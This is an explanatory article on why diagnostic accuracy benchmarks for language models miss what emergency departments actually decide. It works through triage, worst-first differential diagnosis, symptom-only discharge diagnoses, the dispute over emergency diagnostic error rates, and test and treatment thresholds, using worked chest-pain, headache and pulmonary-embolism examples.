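# Why diagnostic accuracy benchmarks do not measure emergency-department medicine

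## What does an emergency department decide, and what does a diagnostic benchmark score?

Emergency medicine deals with sudden illness and injury. Its patients mostly arrive without an appointment, and many are undifferentiated, meaning they have a symptom but no established cause for it. Researchers are testing whether artificial intelligence can help emergency staff. Most of the interest is in large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind chatbots. Much of the testing relies on diagnostic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of patient cases, each paired with one diagnosis that counts as correct. A system's score is usually the share of cases in which it names that diagnosis.

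### One patient with chest pain

Chest pain is the second most common reason adults come to emergency departments in the United States, after injuries. A 58-year-old woman, for example, might walk in after an hour of chest pressure, slightly nauseated and short of breath.

A nurse sees her first and performs triage, the sorting of patients on arrival by how urgently they need care. In *From Triage to Discharge*, a survey of language technology in emergency care, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out that in most departments only nurses do this, and that they follow a structured protocol instead of reasoning towards a diagnosis. The nurse has only what the woman reports, how she looks and breathes, her pulse and skin, and her vital signs.

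In 94% of US departments, nurses triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. If not, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, or whether the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. If none of these applies, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource (blood tests, scans, intravenous drugs and so on) the department will need before it can decide where the patient goes. Finally, the nurse checks whether the vital signs are a reason to reconsider the level. For an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is enough.

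| ESI level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a life-saving intervention immediately | Chest pain with very low blood pressure and failing circulation |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress | Chest pain that could be a heart attack, in a stable patient |
| 3 | Stable, needs more than one kind of resource | Abdominal pain that calls for blood tests and a scan |
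| 4 | Stable, needs one kind of resource | A cut that needs stitches |
| 5 | Stable, needs none | A repeat prescription |

The woman gets level 2. The level reflects her risk at that moment and is neither a diagnosis nor a forecast of where she will go after the emergency department. A patient unconscious from low blood sugar gets level 1 and may still go home once staff have corrected it.

Within ten minutes of her arrival, someone should also have recorded and read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart attacks show clearly on an ECG, and those patients go straight to treatment that reopens the blocked artery. Her ECG is normal, which is reassuring but does not rule out an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, which includes heart attacks). Gulati, Levy and colleagues (2021), who wrote the chest pain guideline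 of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, report that up to 6% of patients with a developing acute coronary syndrome leave the emergency department after a normal ECG. They set three goals for a patient like her: to identify life-threatening causes, to determine whether she is stable, and to judge whether she needs a hospital bed or can safely have the rest of her care as an outpatient.

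The physician then asks the patient what the pain is like, when it began, where it spreads, what brings it on or eases it and what came with it, goes through her risk factors and examines her. The physician uses this information to form a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain her symptoms. Many of the possible causes of chest pain are fairly harmless, such as inflamed rib cartilage or an irritated esophagus. But the list also includes several must-not-miss diagnoses, conditions that cause death or lasting damage if nobody finds them quickly. Besides acute coronary syndrome, the guideline lists pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lungs), aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery), a ruptured esophagus and tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lungs and heart). *How to think like an emergency care provider* (Al-Azri,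 2020) gives a longer list of worst cases for chest pain that includes pneumonia and fluid pressing on the heart. Only 5.1% of emergency patients with chest pain turn out to have an acute coronary syndrome, and more than half have a cause outside the heart.

The physician orders tests to move conditions up or down that list. The main test here measures troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. Staff should measure it as soon as possible and then again, because a rising or falling level indicates a recent injury. A raised level shows that the heart muscle is injured, but not why. A chest X-ray may reveal pneumonia or a collapsed lung. It can also hint at aortic dissection, though it misses too many dissections to rule one out. Physicians can rule out a condition when it is so unlikely that testing for it further would do more harm than good, and that threshold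 depends on the condition and the test.

Staff start treatment before all this is finished. In Al-Azri's account of emergency reasoning, support for life, organs and limbs comes before the detailed history, the examination and the investigations. If the woman's oxygen level dropped sharply, the staff would support her breathing first and find out afterwards whether the cause was a clot, an infection or a collapsed lung. Nurses and physicians make such decisions from what they can see and measure at the bedside, whether or not they have a cause in mind.

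The last decision is whether to discharge, observe, admit or transfer the patient, which is called disposition. By now the physician has the history, the examination, at least one ECG and the blood results, and uses a decision pathway that sorts patients by risk. In the broad scheme given by *Chest Pain Evaluation* (2023), a summary of the guideline for family doctors, low-risk patients can go home, those at intermediate risk should preferably have a CT scan of the coronary arteries, and those at high risk need a referral for angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter to the heart and injects dye. Gulati and colleagues want stable patients to share in the decision, with information about their risk, the radiation, the costs and the alternatives. Al-Azri mentions that social and administrative factors also affect the decision, as does whether the hospital has the resources to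 spare.

Suppose the woman's second troponin is normal, her ECG has not changed and nothing points to the other dangerous conditions. The physician judges her at low risk and sends her home with advice on when to return, although nobody has established what caused the pain. Al-Azri notes that a final diagnosis may not be possible in an emergency department, and her visit is complete without one.

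### What a test result does to a probability

Any of the tests above can miss a disease that is there or flag one that is not. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. A difference in pulse between two limbs is a classic sign of aortic dissection, but Gulati and colleagues put its sensitivity at only 30%, so a doctor who relied on that sign alone would miss seven dissections in ten.

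Calculating the probability that a particular patient is ill requires the probability before the test as well as the test's sensitivity and specificity. The probability before the test depends on how common the condition is among similar patients. The table shows results for 1,000 people with chest pain, of whom 50 (5%) have an acute coronary syndrome, close to the guideline's 5.1%. It uses a hypothetical test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

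| | Acute coronary syndrome | No acute coronary syndrome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Test negative | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Before the test, each patient has a 5% probability of having the syndrome. After a positive result, the probability is 45 out of 235, or about 19%. Most positive results are therefore false positives, even though the test detects nine in ten cases. After a negative result, the probability is 5 out of 765, or about 0.7%.

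The same test result implies a different probability of disease in a group where the disease is more common. If half of the 1,000 patients had the syndrome, a positive result would raise the probability from 50% to 82%, and a negative result would lower it only to 11%, so about one in nine patients who tested negative would still have the syndrome.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The test in the table is right for 45 plus 760, or 805, of the 1,000 patients, so its accuracy is 80.5%. A doctor who told all 1,000 patients that their hearts were fine would have an accuracy of 95% but a sensitivity of zero. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to warn against reporting accuracy alone when a condition is rare.

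### How a diagnostic benchmark works

McKinney and colleagues define a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks and a scoring procedure. In a diagnostic benchmark, the system reads a case text, which is a written account of a patient, and gives a diagnosis or a ranked list of diagnoses. The scoring procedure compares the system's answer with a reference diagnosis, which the benchmark's builder counts as correct and withholds from the system.

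A well-known source of such cases is a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. At Massachusetts General Hospital conferences, an expert physician hears a patient's history and preliminary test results and must reason from them to a final diagnosis. The journal publishes lightly edited transcripts, generally as puzzles that end in a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) started with 326 of these transcripts and excluded 23 that discussed how to manage the patient and were not mainly about diagnosis. The researchers removed the final diagnosis, the expert's discussion and any later scans or biopsies from the rest, then asked an LLM for a differential diagnosis.

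The usual score for a ranked list is top-k accuracy, which Srirag and colleagues call Recall@K. It is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the system's first k answers. If a system puts the reference diagnosis first in 50 of 100 cases and among its first ten answers in 70, its top-1 accuracy is 50% and its top-10 accuracy is 70%. The other answers on the list do not affect the score. Human reviewers or another LLM can judge whether a free-text answer matches the reference, for example whether "heart attack" counts as a match for "acute coronary syndrome".

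Benchmarks draw their cases from very different sources. Early LLM benchmarks such as MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing examination, used multiple-choice questions, so the correct answer was always among the options. McKinney and colleagues consider such tests an early signal of performance that captures factual recall more than usefulness in practice. Published puzzle cases like those from the Boston conferences have no answer options, but an author has already selected and arranged the facts.

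Cases from real records are closer to an ordinary day's patients, especially if the benchmark's builder takes them consecutively. The reference answer may then be a diagnosis code in the chart or the consensus of an expert panel. But hospital staff keep adding to a record as the visit goes on. If the builder leaves in the antibiotics a patient received, a system meant to spot sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) has a clue that nobody had at the time. Srirag and colleagues found that triage studies typically used notes containing information from later in the visit, and they conclude that this inflates the reported accuracy.

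Testing computers on cases goes back to Ledley and Lusted's *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959). *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) credits them with advocating case-based benchmarks as the standard. It is the preprint of a 2026 study in *Science* that included real emergency patients. Early work in the field usually aimed at a correct diagnosis from everything in the medical record. The commentary *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited* explains that this was partly because the computers of the time processed data in batches and could not support a decision step by step.

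Some tests of AI for emergency care score triage levels or predictions of whether a patient will need admission, rather than diagnoses. Of the 46 papers in the survey by Srirag and colleagues, five deal with triage and six with disposition. The other 35 deal with diagnosis and assessment, a group that also includes note-writing and X-ray reports.

The woman with chest pain would make an awkward benchmark case. Her record contains a symptom, a series of normal results and a decision to send her home, so a builder would have to find a diagnosis from a later visit or leave her out. Her visit and a typical diagnostic benchmark pose these questions:

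| | In the emergency department | In a diagnostic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | How long can this patient safely wait? | No question |
| Cause | Could this be something that will kill or disable her soon? | Which disease is the reference diagnosis? |
| Information | Do we know enough to act, and if not, which test comes next? | What does the supplied text point to? |
| Treatment | What does she need now, whatever the cause? | No question |
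| End of the task | Should she go home, stay for observation, or go to a ward or another hospital? | Is the reference diagnosis among the first k answers? |

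## Why do emergency physicians look for dangerous conditions before likely ones?

The physician who saw the woman with chest pain considered a torn aorta before inflamed rib cartilage, although inflamed cartilage is far more common. Inflamed cartilage usually heals even if no one diagnoses it, while a torn aorta can kill within hours, and prompt surgery can often prevent that. Emergency physicians therefore rank possible causes by how much harm a delay would do as well as by how likely each one is.

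### The order of reasoning

Most doctors learn to diagnose by taking a full history, examining the patient, forming hypotheses and ordering tests to decide between them. Al-Azri argues that this method is poorly suited to emergency departments, because important information is missing in about a third of visits and more often in critical ones. Al-Azri's alternative is a sequence of eight steps, lettered A to H.

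Step A, awareness of the situation, lasts for the whole visit. The physician keeps estimating how much time there is to think and how much to act, and revises the estimate as the patient's condition changes. Step B is immediate support, which the woman with chest pain would have received if her oxygen level had dropped. It takes little analysis because the physician recognizes a pattern, such as failing circulation, and follows a rehearsed protocol.

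Step C is for patients who are stable but might deteriorate. The physician goes through the worst conditions that could cause the complaint and excludes or controls each one. The physician does not look for a working diagnosis in the ordinary way until step D. Steps E and F cover further treatment and the decision to send the patient home, keep them for observation or admit them to a ward. Step G is a reminder that some groups, such as pregnant women and the elderly, may need a different approach at every step. In step H, the physician reviews the case to learn from it.

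Al-Azri considers step C one of the hardest parts of emergency care, because a patient who seems unremarkable can deteriorate within moments, and complains that training neglects it. Doctors return to the worst cases in step F, because a patient who goes home loses the monitoring that a ward provides. Al-Azri proposed the model for teaching and did not test whether doctors who follow it miss fewer dangerous conditions.

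Teachers of emergency medicine widely accept the principle of looking for dangerous conditions first. In *IFEM model curriculum*, a 2024 paper for the International Federation for Emergency Medicine (IFEM), Cevik, Cakal and colleagues asked 57 emergency physicians from 27 countries what every new medical graduate should know. One item stated that emergency physicians may lack the information, time and resources to reach a final diagnosis, so they arrange their differential diagnoses to exclude threats to life, organ and limb. Fifty of the 57 (87.7%) rated this a "must have", and the other seven rated it "good to have". Only the principle that urgent patients come first scored higher. The federation now recommends that all medical schools teach students to put worst-case scenarios first.

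About half of the people invited to the survey took part, and two-thirds of those worked in high-income countries. The survey also measured what specialists want students to learn, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of patients' outcomes. However, its results fit what physicians say about their own work. Ebrahimian, Hashemi-Amrei and Monesan (2018), in *Exploring Factors Affecting the Emergency Specialists' Decision-Making in Case of Emergencies*, interviewed 14 specialists at two Iranian hospitals and found that their common aim was to recognize acute threats. They relied more on signs and symptoms than on the type of disease. One said that a patient who might have a brain hemorrhage gets intensive care until the scan result arrives.

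### Chest pain

Common harmless causes of chest pain include inflamed rib cartilage, a strained muscle, acid reflux and panic attacks. Inflamed cartilage typically hurts when pressed, and reflux tends to burn and get worse after meals. But some people who are having a heart attack also hurt when a doctor presses on the chest, and some feel better after an antacid. A physician who stopped at the first harmless explanation that fitted would send a few patients with heart attacks home.

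It is safer to take the dangerous causes one at a time and look for evidence for and against each:

| Dangerous cause | What raises suspicion | What helps to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | Pressure that spreads to an arm or the jaw, sweating, nausea | Repeated ECGs and troponin tests |
| Pulmonary embolism | Sudden breathlessness, pain on breathing in, a swollen leg, recent surgery | In a patient at low risk, a normal D-dimer (a blood test for fragments of clot) makes it very unlikely; otherwise a CT scan of the lung arteries |
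| Aortic dissection | Abrupt, severe pain, often reaching the back; a weaker pulse in one arm | CT scan of the aorta with injected dye |
| Tension pneumothorax | Severe breathlessness, no breath sounds on one side, falling blood pressure | Examination at the bedside; the physician releases the trapped air without waiting for an X-ray |
| Ruptured esophagus | Pain after violent vomiting, air under the skin of the neck | CT scan, often with swallowed dye |

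Few patients need everything in the last column. For example, someone who is breathing comfortably, with normal blood pressure and equal breath sounds on both sides, does not have a tension pneumothorax, and a physician can find that out in a minute with a stethoscope.

Emergency physicians often look for a dangerous disease and don't find one. *Chief Complaints, Underlying Diagnoses, and Mortality in Adult, Non-trauma Emergency Department Visits* reports that 18.5% of 17,177 chest-pain visits in the Region of Southern Denmark from 2016 to 2018 ended with a diagnosis of circulatory disease. This group includes heart attacks, lung clots and aortic dissections, along with much less urgent conditions. Physicians were right to consider the dangerous diseases in the other four-fifths of visits, even though diagnosing them would usually have been wrong.

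### A sudden headache

Most headaches in emergency departments are also harmless. A migraine typically builds over minutes or hours, throbs, and comes with nausea and sensitivity to light. A tension-type headache presses on both sides of the head and is rarely severe. A headache that reaches full force within a minute is more worrying, because it may be caused by a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain, usually from a burst bulge in an artery. A patient can walk into the department after the first bleed and die of a second, which specialists can often prevent by sealing the artery.

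Al-Azri lists ten worst cases for headache. Not all of them begin in the brain, so even a perfect brain scan would not exclude them all. The table takes five of the ten:

| Dangerous cause | What raises suspicion | What helps to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid hemorrhage | Full force within a minute, fainting, stiff neck | A CT scan within six hours of onset finds nearly all cases; later, the physician may also need a lumbar puncture (a sample of the fluid around the spinal cord) or a scan of the arteries |
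| Meningitis | Fever, stiff neck, confusion | Lumbar puncture; if suspicion is strong, antibiotics come first |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | Other people in the house are ill too, or there is a faulty heater | A blood test for carbon monoxide; an ordinary fingertip oxygen sensor can give a falsely normal reading |
| Temporal arteritis (inflamed arteries in the scalp) | Age over 50, tender scalp, jaw pain on chewing | Blood tests for inflammation, then a biopsy; steroids come first if sight is at risk |
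| Acute angle-closure glaucoma | A red, painful eye, blurred vision, halos around lights | Measuring the pressure in the eye |

Suppose a 34-year-old man's headache reached full force within a minute while he was lifting weights. His physician lists five possible causes: subarachnoid hemorrhage, a tear in a neck artery, a clot in the veins of the brain, meningitis, and a spasm of the brain's arteries. The examination, a CT scan three hours after the headache began, and a scan of the arteries and veins are all normal. The man goes home with pain relief and an appointment with a neurologist. He has two more such headaches before the appointment, and the neurologist diagnoses primary exercise headache, a harmless condition.

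That diagnosis was not on the emergency physician's list, and nobody could have established it that day, because the international criteria for primary exercise headache require at least two episodes. The criteria for the most common form of migraine require five attacks, so even a typical first migraine does not meet them.

If a benchmark takes the neurologist's diagnosis as its reference and scores the first five answers, the emergency physician's list scores zero. A list of migraine, tension-type headache, exercise headache, cluster headache and sinusitis counts as correct, although a physician who acted on it alone might never have ordered the scan. A thorough physician would think of both kinds of condition, and a ten-item list has room for both, but its score would be the same with or without the hemorrhage.

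### Going home with a symptom as the diagnosis

Many patients leave an emergency department with a diagnosis that only restates their complaint. Wen, Espinola and colleagues (2015), in *Do Emergency Department Patients Receive a Pathological Diagnosis?*, measured how many, using a national survey of US hospitals from 1993 to 2009. They took adults who went home after coming in with one of the three most common complaints. Two emergency physicians sorted the discharge diagnoses into those that name a disease, such as gallstone pain, and those that name a symptom, such as "abdominal pain". The share of visits with only a symptom was:

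| Complaint | All years | 1993 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 45% | 37% | 48% |
| Abdominal pain | 29% | 21% | 34% |
| Headache | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Any of the three | 34% | 28% | 37% |

These figures exclude any visit in which at least one of up to three recorded diagnoses was a disease. Wen and colleagues had expected the share to fall as tests improved, but it rose.

The American data are old, but recent Australian figures show a similar pattern. According to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) page *Principal diagnosis*, symptoms, signs and abnormal findings made up 21% of emergency presentations in 2017–18, second only to injuries and poisoning. By 2024–25, when the country had 9.1 million presentations, they were the most common group of diagnoses. AIHW's *Care provided in emergency departments* attributes the lack of specific diagnoses to a focus on symptoms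 and immediate needs, which often does not require a search for causes or leave time for one. *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* reports that 100 of 686 medical patients at one hospital still had no specific diagnosis when they were admitted.

An entry such as "chest pain, heart attack ruled out" can be a correct result because it records what the physician has established, which is that the patient has pain and a heart attack is now very unlikely. In *The AHRQ Diagnostic Errors Study*, Pines (2022) gives the example of the HEART score, which adds up points for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of 3 after appropriate testing means about a 1% short-term risk of a cardiac event. About ten of every 1,000 such patients will have an event, and sending each of them home may still have been reasonable. Writing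 "inflamed rib cartilage" without evidence for it would look more complete, but it might persuade the next doctor to stop looking for the cause.

Normal troponin results do not exclude a torn aorta or unstable angina, a form of acute coronary syndrome in which heart muscle is short of blood but has not yet died. A symptom in the record also does not prove that anyone looked for dangerous causes. Wen and colleagues mention other reasons for recording a symptom, including a physician's personal style, fear of lawsuits and the belief that it justifies a higher bill.

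Some patients who leave without a diagnosis are still in danger. *Acute patients discharged without an established diagnosis* cites studies in which 0.8% to 3% of patients with nonspecific diagnoses died within 30 days and up to 30% returned to hospital as acute patients. In other studies, patients with such diagnoses accounted for 11% to 20% of all deaths in the days or weeks after an emergency visit. That share is not clearly disproportionate, since nonspecific diagnoses make up 15% to 50% of acute hospital discharges. But the deaths are a good reason to check what happens to these patients before counting their visits as successes.

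### The case against starting with the worst

A physician who always has the worst case in mind will be tempted to test for it every time. Pines, an emergency physician, follows the rule "if in any doubt, CT" for abdominal pain, and would scan every older patient whose pain is new. He does this because abdominal scans have surprised him more often than any other emergency test. Treating every complaint and every dangerous condition this way causes many false alarms. Suppose a patient has none of five dangerous conditions, and each of five independent tests correctly clears 90% of people without the disease. The chance that all five tests clear the patient is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The other 41% of such patients get at least one false alarm, which leads to more scans, more radiation and sometimes a risky procedure, while other people wait for the bed.

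Defenders of the approach can accept all this, because physicians can consider a condition first without ordering a scan. Questions and an examination take little time or money, and scores such as HEART exist partly so that low-risk patients can avoid further tests. How many tests physicians avoid this way depends on how much risk they, their patients and the courts will accept. Pines recommends written protocols partly as protection against lawsuits, so the wish to avoid blame is clearly one motive.

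A second objection is that the exact cause often decides the treatment. A clot and a bleed in the brain can produce the same weakness in an arm, and a drug that dissolves the clot would make the bleed worse. One Canadian study includes a chest-pain case of this kind, described in ACEP Now (2023), a magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians. The emergency team found a raised troponin and referred the patient to cardiology, but the patient had an aortic dissection and died of it. The standard drugs for a heart attack hinder clotting, which is dangerous when the aorta is torn.

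The team in that case did find something dangerous, but aortic dissection is also on the worst-case list for chest pain, and a raised troponin does not rule it out. Worst-first reasoning would have required the team to keep checking the list after the first alarming result. The case is therefore more an argument against stopping early than against worst-first reasoning.

Looking for dangerous conditions first is harder to defend when patients are dizzy. Newman-Toker, Peterson, Badihian and colleagues estimate in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022) that more than a million of the nearly five million Americans who come in dizzy each year have a harmless inner-ear disorder, and that emergency departments misdiagnose over 80% of these cases. In one trial, emergency teams correctly diagnosed 9 of 68 such patients, while a specialist who had only a brief history and recordings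 of eye movements from the visit correctly diagnosed 50. A doctor can often cure the most common of these disorders with a few guided head movements, so patients who are misdiagnosed can miss a simple treatment. The same eye signs also help distinguish an inner-ear disorder from a stroke, so identifying the harmless cause is part of excluding the dangerous one.

The Strategy Unit, an analysis team in England's National Health Service, interprets the research as suggesting that a specific diagnosis may reduce patients' anxiety and unplanned returns to hospital. That would be a good reason for physicians to explain clearly what they have excluded and who will look into the rest, but it would not justify guessing at a diagnosis.

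### The dispute over emergency diagnostic error

The review by Newman-Toker and colleagues started a public dispute about how often emergency departments get diagnoses wrong. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, commissioned the review and published it in December 2022. The reviewers estimated from 279 studies that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error, 2.0% a preventable harm from such an error, 0.3% a serious harm and 0.2% a death. If these rates held for all 130 million US visits a year, there would be over 7 million errors and about 250,000 deaths annually.

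Those overall rates come from three studies, none of them American:

| Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 5.7% of visits with an error | A weighted average of 4.1% among patients who went home from a Spanish hospital and 12.3% among patients admitted to a Swiss one |
| 2.0% with a preventable harm | 10 of 503 patients in Canada |
| 0.2% with a death | 1 of the same 503 patients |

The chest-pain patient with the torn aorta was the only one who died. The Spanish researchers compared 250 patients who came back within 72 hours with 250 who did not, and found errors in 20% of those who came back and 4% of those who did not. Fewer than 1% of all patients came back, so the overall error rate was close to 4%.

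Nine organizations of US emergency physicians objected to a draft of the AHRQ report in the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They argued that the foreign hospitals studied were a poor guide to American ones, since Spain had no specialist training in emergency medicine until 2011 and Switzerland still had none. In the Canadian study, fully qualified specialists were the main doctors for fewer than half of the patients. The organizations also rejected using malpractice claims to explain errors, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and the claims don't show how many patients were treated well.

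The organizations objected mainly to what the reviewers had counted as an error. An emergency physician may correctly record "chest pain" after excluding the dangerous causes, and a ward team with more time may later find the cause. The organizations said that calling the first diagnosis wrong for that reason was a misrepresentation. They added that searching for every possible cause in the emergency department would be very costly and would put patients at risk. The reviewers had used a National Academy of Medicine definition under which a diagnosis can be an error even if nobody made an avoidable mistake.

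Swiss researchers compared the emergency diagnoses of 755 patients with their diagnoses at discharge from hospital, which the researchers took as correct. The two differed in 42% of patients, but the researchers judged the difference clinically meaningful in only 12% of all patients. Requiring an exact match would therefore have counted another 30% as misdiagnosed over differences of little consequence. Of the patients with a meaningful difference, 8.6% died in hospital, compared with 3.8% of the rest, and their average stay was 10.3 days rather than 6.9. The comparison cannot show how many of those deaths a better first diagnosis would have prevented, since some of these patients may have been harder to diagnose and treat.

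The estimate of deaths is much weaker. One death among 503 patients is compatible with a true rate from 0.005% to 1.1%, which ACEP Now converts into 6,500 to 1.4 million American deaths a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues gave a narrower "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4%, a measure the magazine accuses them of inventing. They defended the figure in Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, noting that it would attribute 6.7% of deaths linked to emergency care to misdiagnosis, which is within the range found by autopsy studies. One critic, Kristen Panthagani, was unpersuaded. Studies of past hospital records give far lower rates, but they miss patients who die at home or go to another hospital. None of this supports a national death toll. Pines, who had reviewed the draft for AHRQ, told the reviewers that their national estimates had "a fatal flaw" and should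 be removed. The agency issued corrections and an addendum in August 2023.

In their reply to emergency physicians, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) called the low overall rates "a testament to the skill and capability of practicing emergency physicians". They argued that work on a few high-risk conditions could prevent much of the serious harm. The evidence on individual diseases supports that argument better than the national totals do, because it comes from many more studies, most of them American. Emergency departments initially miss about 1.5% of heart attacks, between 10% and 28% of cases of most other major dangerous diseases, and 56% of spinal abscesses. They miss 17% of strokes on average, but 4% in patients who arrive with weakness and 40% in those who arrive dizzy.

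These differences suggest that looking for the worst first works best when the symptom makes physicians think of the dangerous disease. Every physician thinks of the heart when a patient has chest pain, but they may not think of an abscess pressing on the spinal cord when a patient has back pain, because few such patients have one. Pines would make the search routine by asking everyone with back pain the same questions about warning signs and examining the nerves to their legs, however ordinary the pain seemed.

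## How likely must a dangerous condition be before doctors test for it?

A physician can ask every patient with back pain about warning signs, because a few questions take little time and harm nobody. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, occupies a scanner that someone else may need, and sometimes shows a harmless abnormality that leads to more tests. Below some probability, a dangerous condition is too unlikely to justify the scan. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows how to calculate that probability from the benefits and harms of the test and of the treatment that may follow it.

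### The threshold model

Suppose first that a doctor can treat a disease but has no test for it. The patient has the disease with probability p. B is the benefit of treating someone who has it, compared with leaving them untreated, and C is the harm of treating someone who does not. Both must be in the same unit, such as deaths per 1,000 patients. On average, treatment gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. The gain and the loss are equal when

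p = C / (B + C)

This probability is the treatment threshold, and the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of having the condition is above it. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. If B is 20 times as large as C, the threshold is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

A test gives the doctor another option, which is to test the patient and treat only if the result is positive. A sick patient tests positive with a probability equal to the test's sensitivity. A well patient tests positive with a probability equal to the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Everyone who has the test also bears its own harm, T. The average results, compared with doing nothing, are:

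| Option | Average gain per patient |
|---|---|
| Neither test nor treat | 0 |
| Test, and treat if positive | p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × false-positive rate × C − T |
| Treat without testing | p × B − (1 − p) × C |

The test threshold is the probability at which testing is exactly as good as doing nothing. Setting the second row equal to zero and solving for p gives

test threshold = (false-positive rate × C + T) / (false-positive rate × C + sensitivity × B)

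At a higher probability, testing is exactly as good as treating straight away. Setting the second row equal to the third gives

threshold for treating without testing = (specificity × C − T) / (specificity × C + false-negative rate × B)

where the false-negative rate is 1 minus the sensitivity. Below the test threshold the doctor should leave the disease alone, between the two thresholds the doctor should test and act on the result, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without waiting for a test.

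Some versions of the derivation leave out T, the harm of the test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) does this, which is reasonable for a sputum sample but not for a scan or a biopsy. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) subtracts T, as the table does.

### An example with numbers

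The numbers in this example are invented. Treating a sick patient brings 20 units of benefit (B = 20), treating a well one does 1 unit of harm (C = 1), and the test does 0.2 units of harm to everyone tested (T = 0.2). The test's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

Test threshold = (0.05 × 1 + 0.2) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 20) = 0.25 / 19.05, or about 1.3%

Threshold for treating without testing = (0.95 × 1 − 0.2) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20) = 0.75 / 1.95, or about 38%

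The next table gives the total gain or loss for 1,000 patients at three starting probabilities:

| Probability of disease | Neither test nor treat | Test, and treat if positive | Treat everyone | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −59.5 | −790 | Neither |
| 5% | 0 | +702.5 | +50 | Test |
| 50% | 0 | +9,275 | +9,500 | Treat |

When 5% of patients have the disease, doctors should test all 1,000, although 950 of them do not have it. A doctor who assumed that nobody had it would be right 95% of the time but would give up 702.5 units of benefit. The most likely answer differs from the best action because a missed case does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that four older models did not reliably adjust their answers to the stated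 harm of each error.

At 1%, ten of the 1,000 patients have the disease, and not testing is still the best policy. Testing would find nine or ten of them, but the harm to everyone else would outweigh the benefit to those few.

Most of the test threshold in this example comes from the harm of the test. If the test were harmless (T = 0), the threshold would fall from 1.3% to about 0.26%. Doctors can therefore justify asking every patient about a condition even when it is too unlikely to justify scanning them all.

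The thresholds also fall when waiting is more dangerous. De Rooij and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors decided whether to test or treat hypothetical patients who had HIV and possibly tuberculosis. Their decisions implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. When a rapid test was available, the test threshold was 8.2% for the stable patient and 0.08% for the unstable one. Emergency staff apply the same logic when they treat a collapsing patient for a cause they have not confirmed.

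### Clots in the lungs

Jeffrey Kline, an American emergency physician, and colleagues used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a test threshold of 1.8% for pulmonary embolism in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004). Lessler, Isserman and colleagues built a separate decision model with somewhat different assumptions in *Testing Low-Risk Patients for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* (2010) and got an average threshold of 1.4%.

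The test is usually a D-dimer, a blood test that can do more harm than good because of the scans that follow it. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, a trial protocol, explains that a positive D-dimer obliges the doctor to order a CT scan. Many people without a clot test positive and are then exposed to the harm of a scan.

Kline's team then looked for a way to recognize patients below the threshold without a blood test. They derived the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC) from 21 pieces of information about 3,148 patients. A patient meets the criteria if they are under 50, have a pulse below 100 and an oxygen saturation of at least 95%, and have none of the following: a bloody cough, estrogen use, swelling in only one leg, an earlier clot, or recent surgery or serious injury. The 58-year-old woman with chest pain is too old to meet them, so a physician who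 suspected a clot would have to order at least a D-dimer.

The relevant measure of such a rule is its failure rate, the share of patients with a reassuring result who have the condition anyway. In the first test of PERC, on 1,427 low-risk patients, the failure rate was 1.4%. That is below the 1.8% threshold, but the margin of error ran from 0.5% to 3.0%, so the true rate could have been above the threshold.

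A larger study, *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria* (Kline, Courtney and colleagues, 2008), settled most of that doubt. It followed 8,138 patients whom doctors at 13 hospitals had decided to test for an embolism. Before seeing any results, the doctors recorded how likely they thought a clot was. They put the probability below 15% for 1,666 patients who also met all eight criteria. Sixteen of these patients (1.0%, margin of error 0.6% to 1.6%) had a clot or died within 45 days. The one patient who died had terminal cancer.

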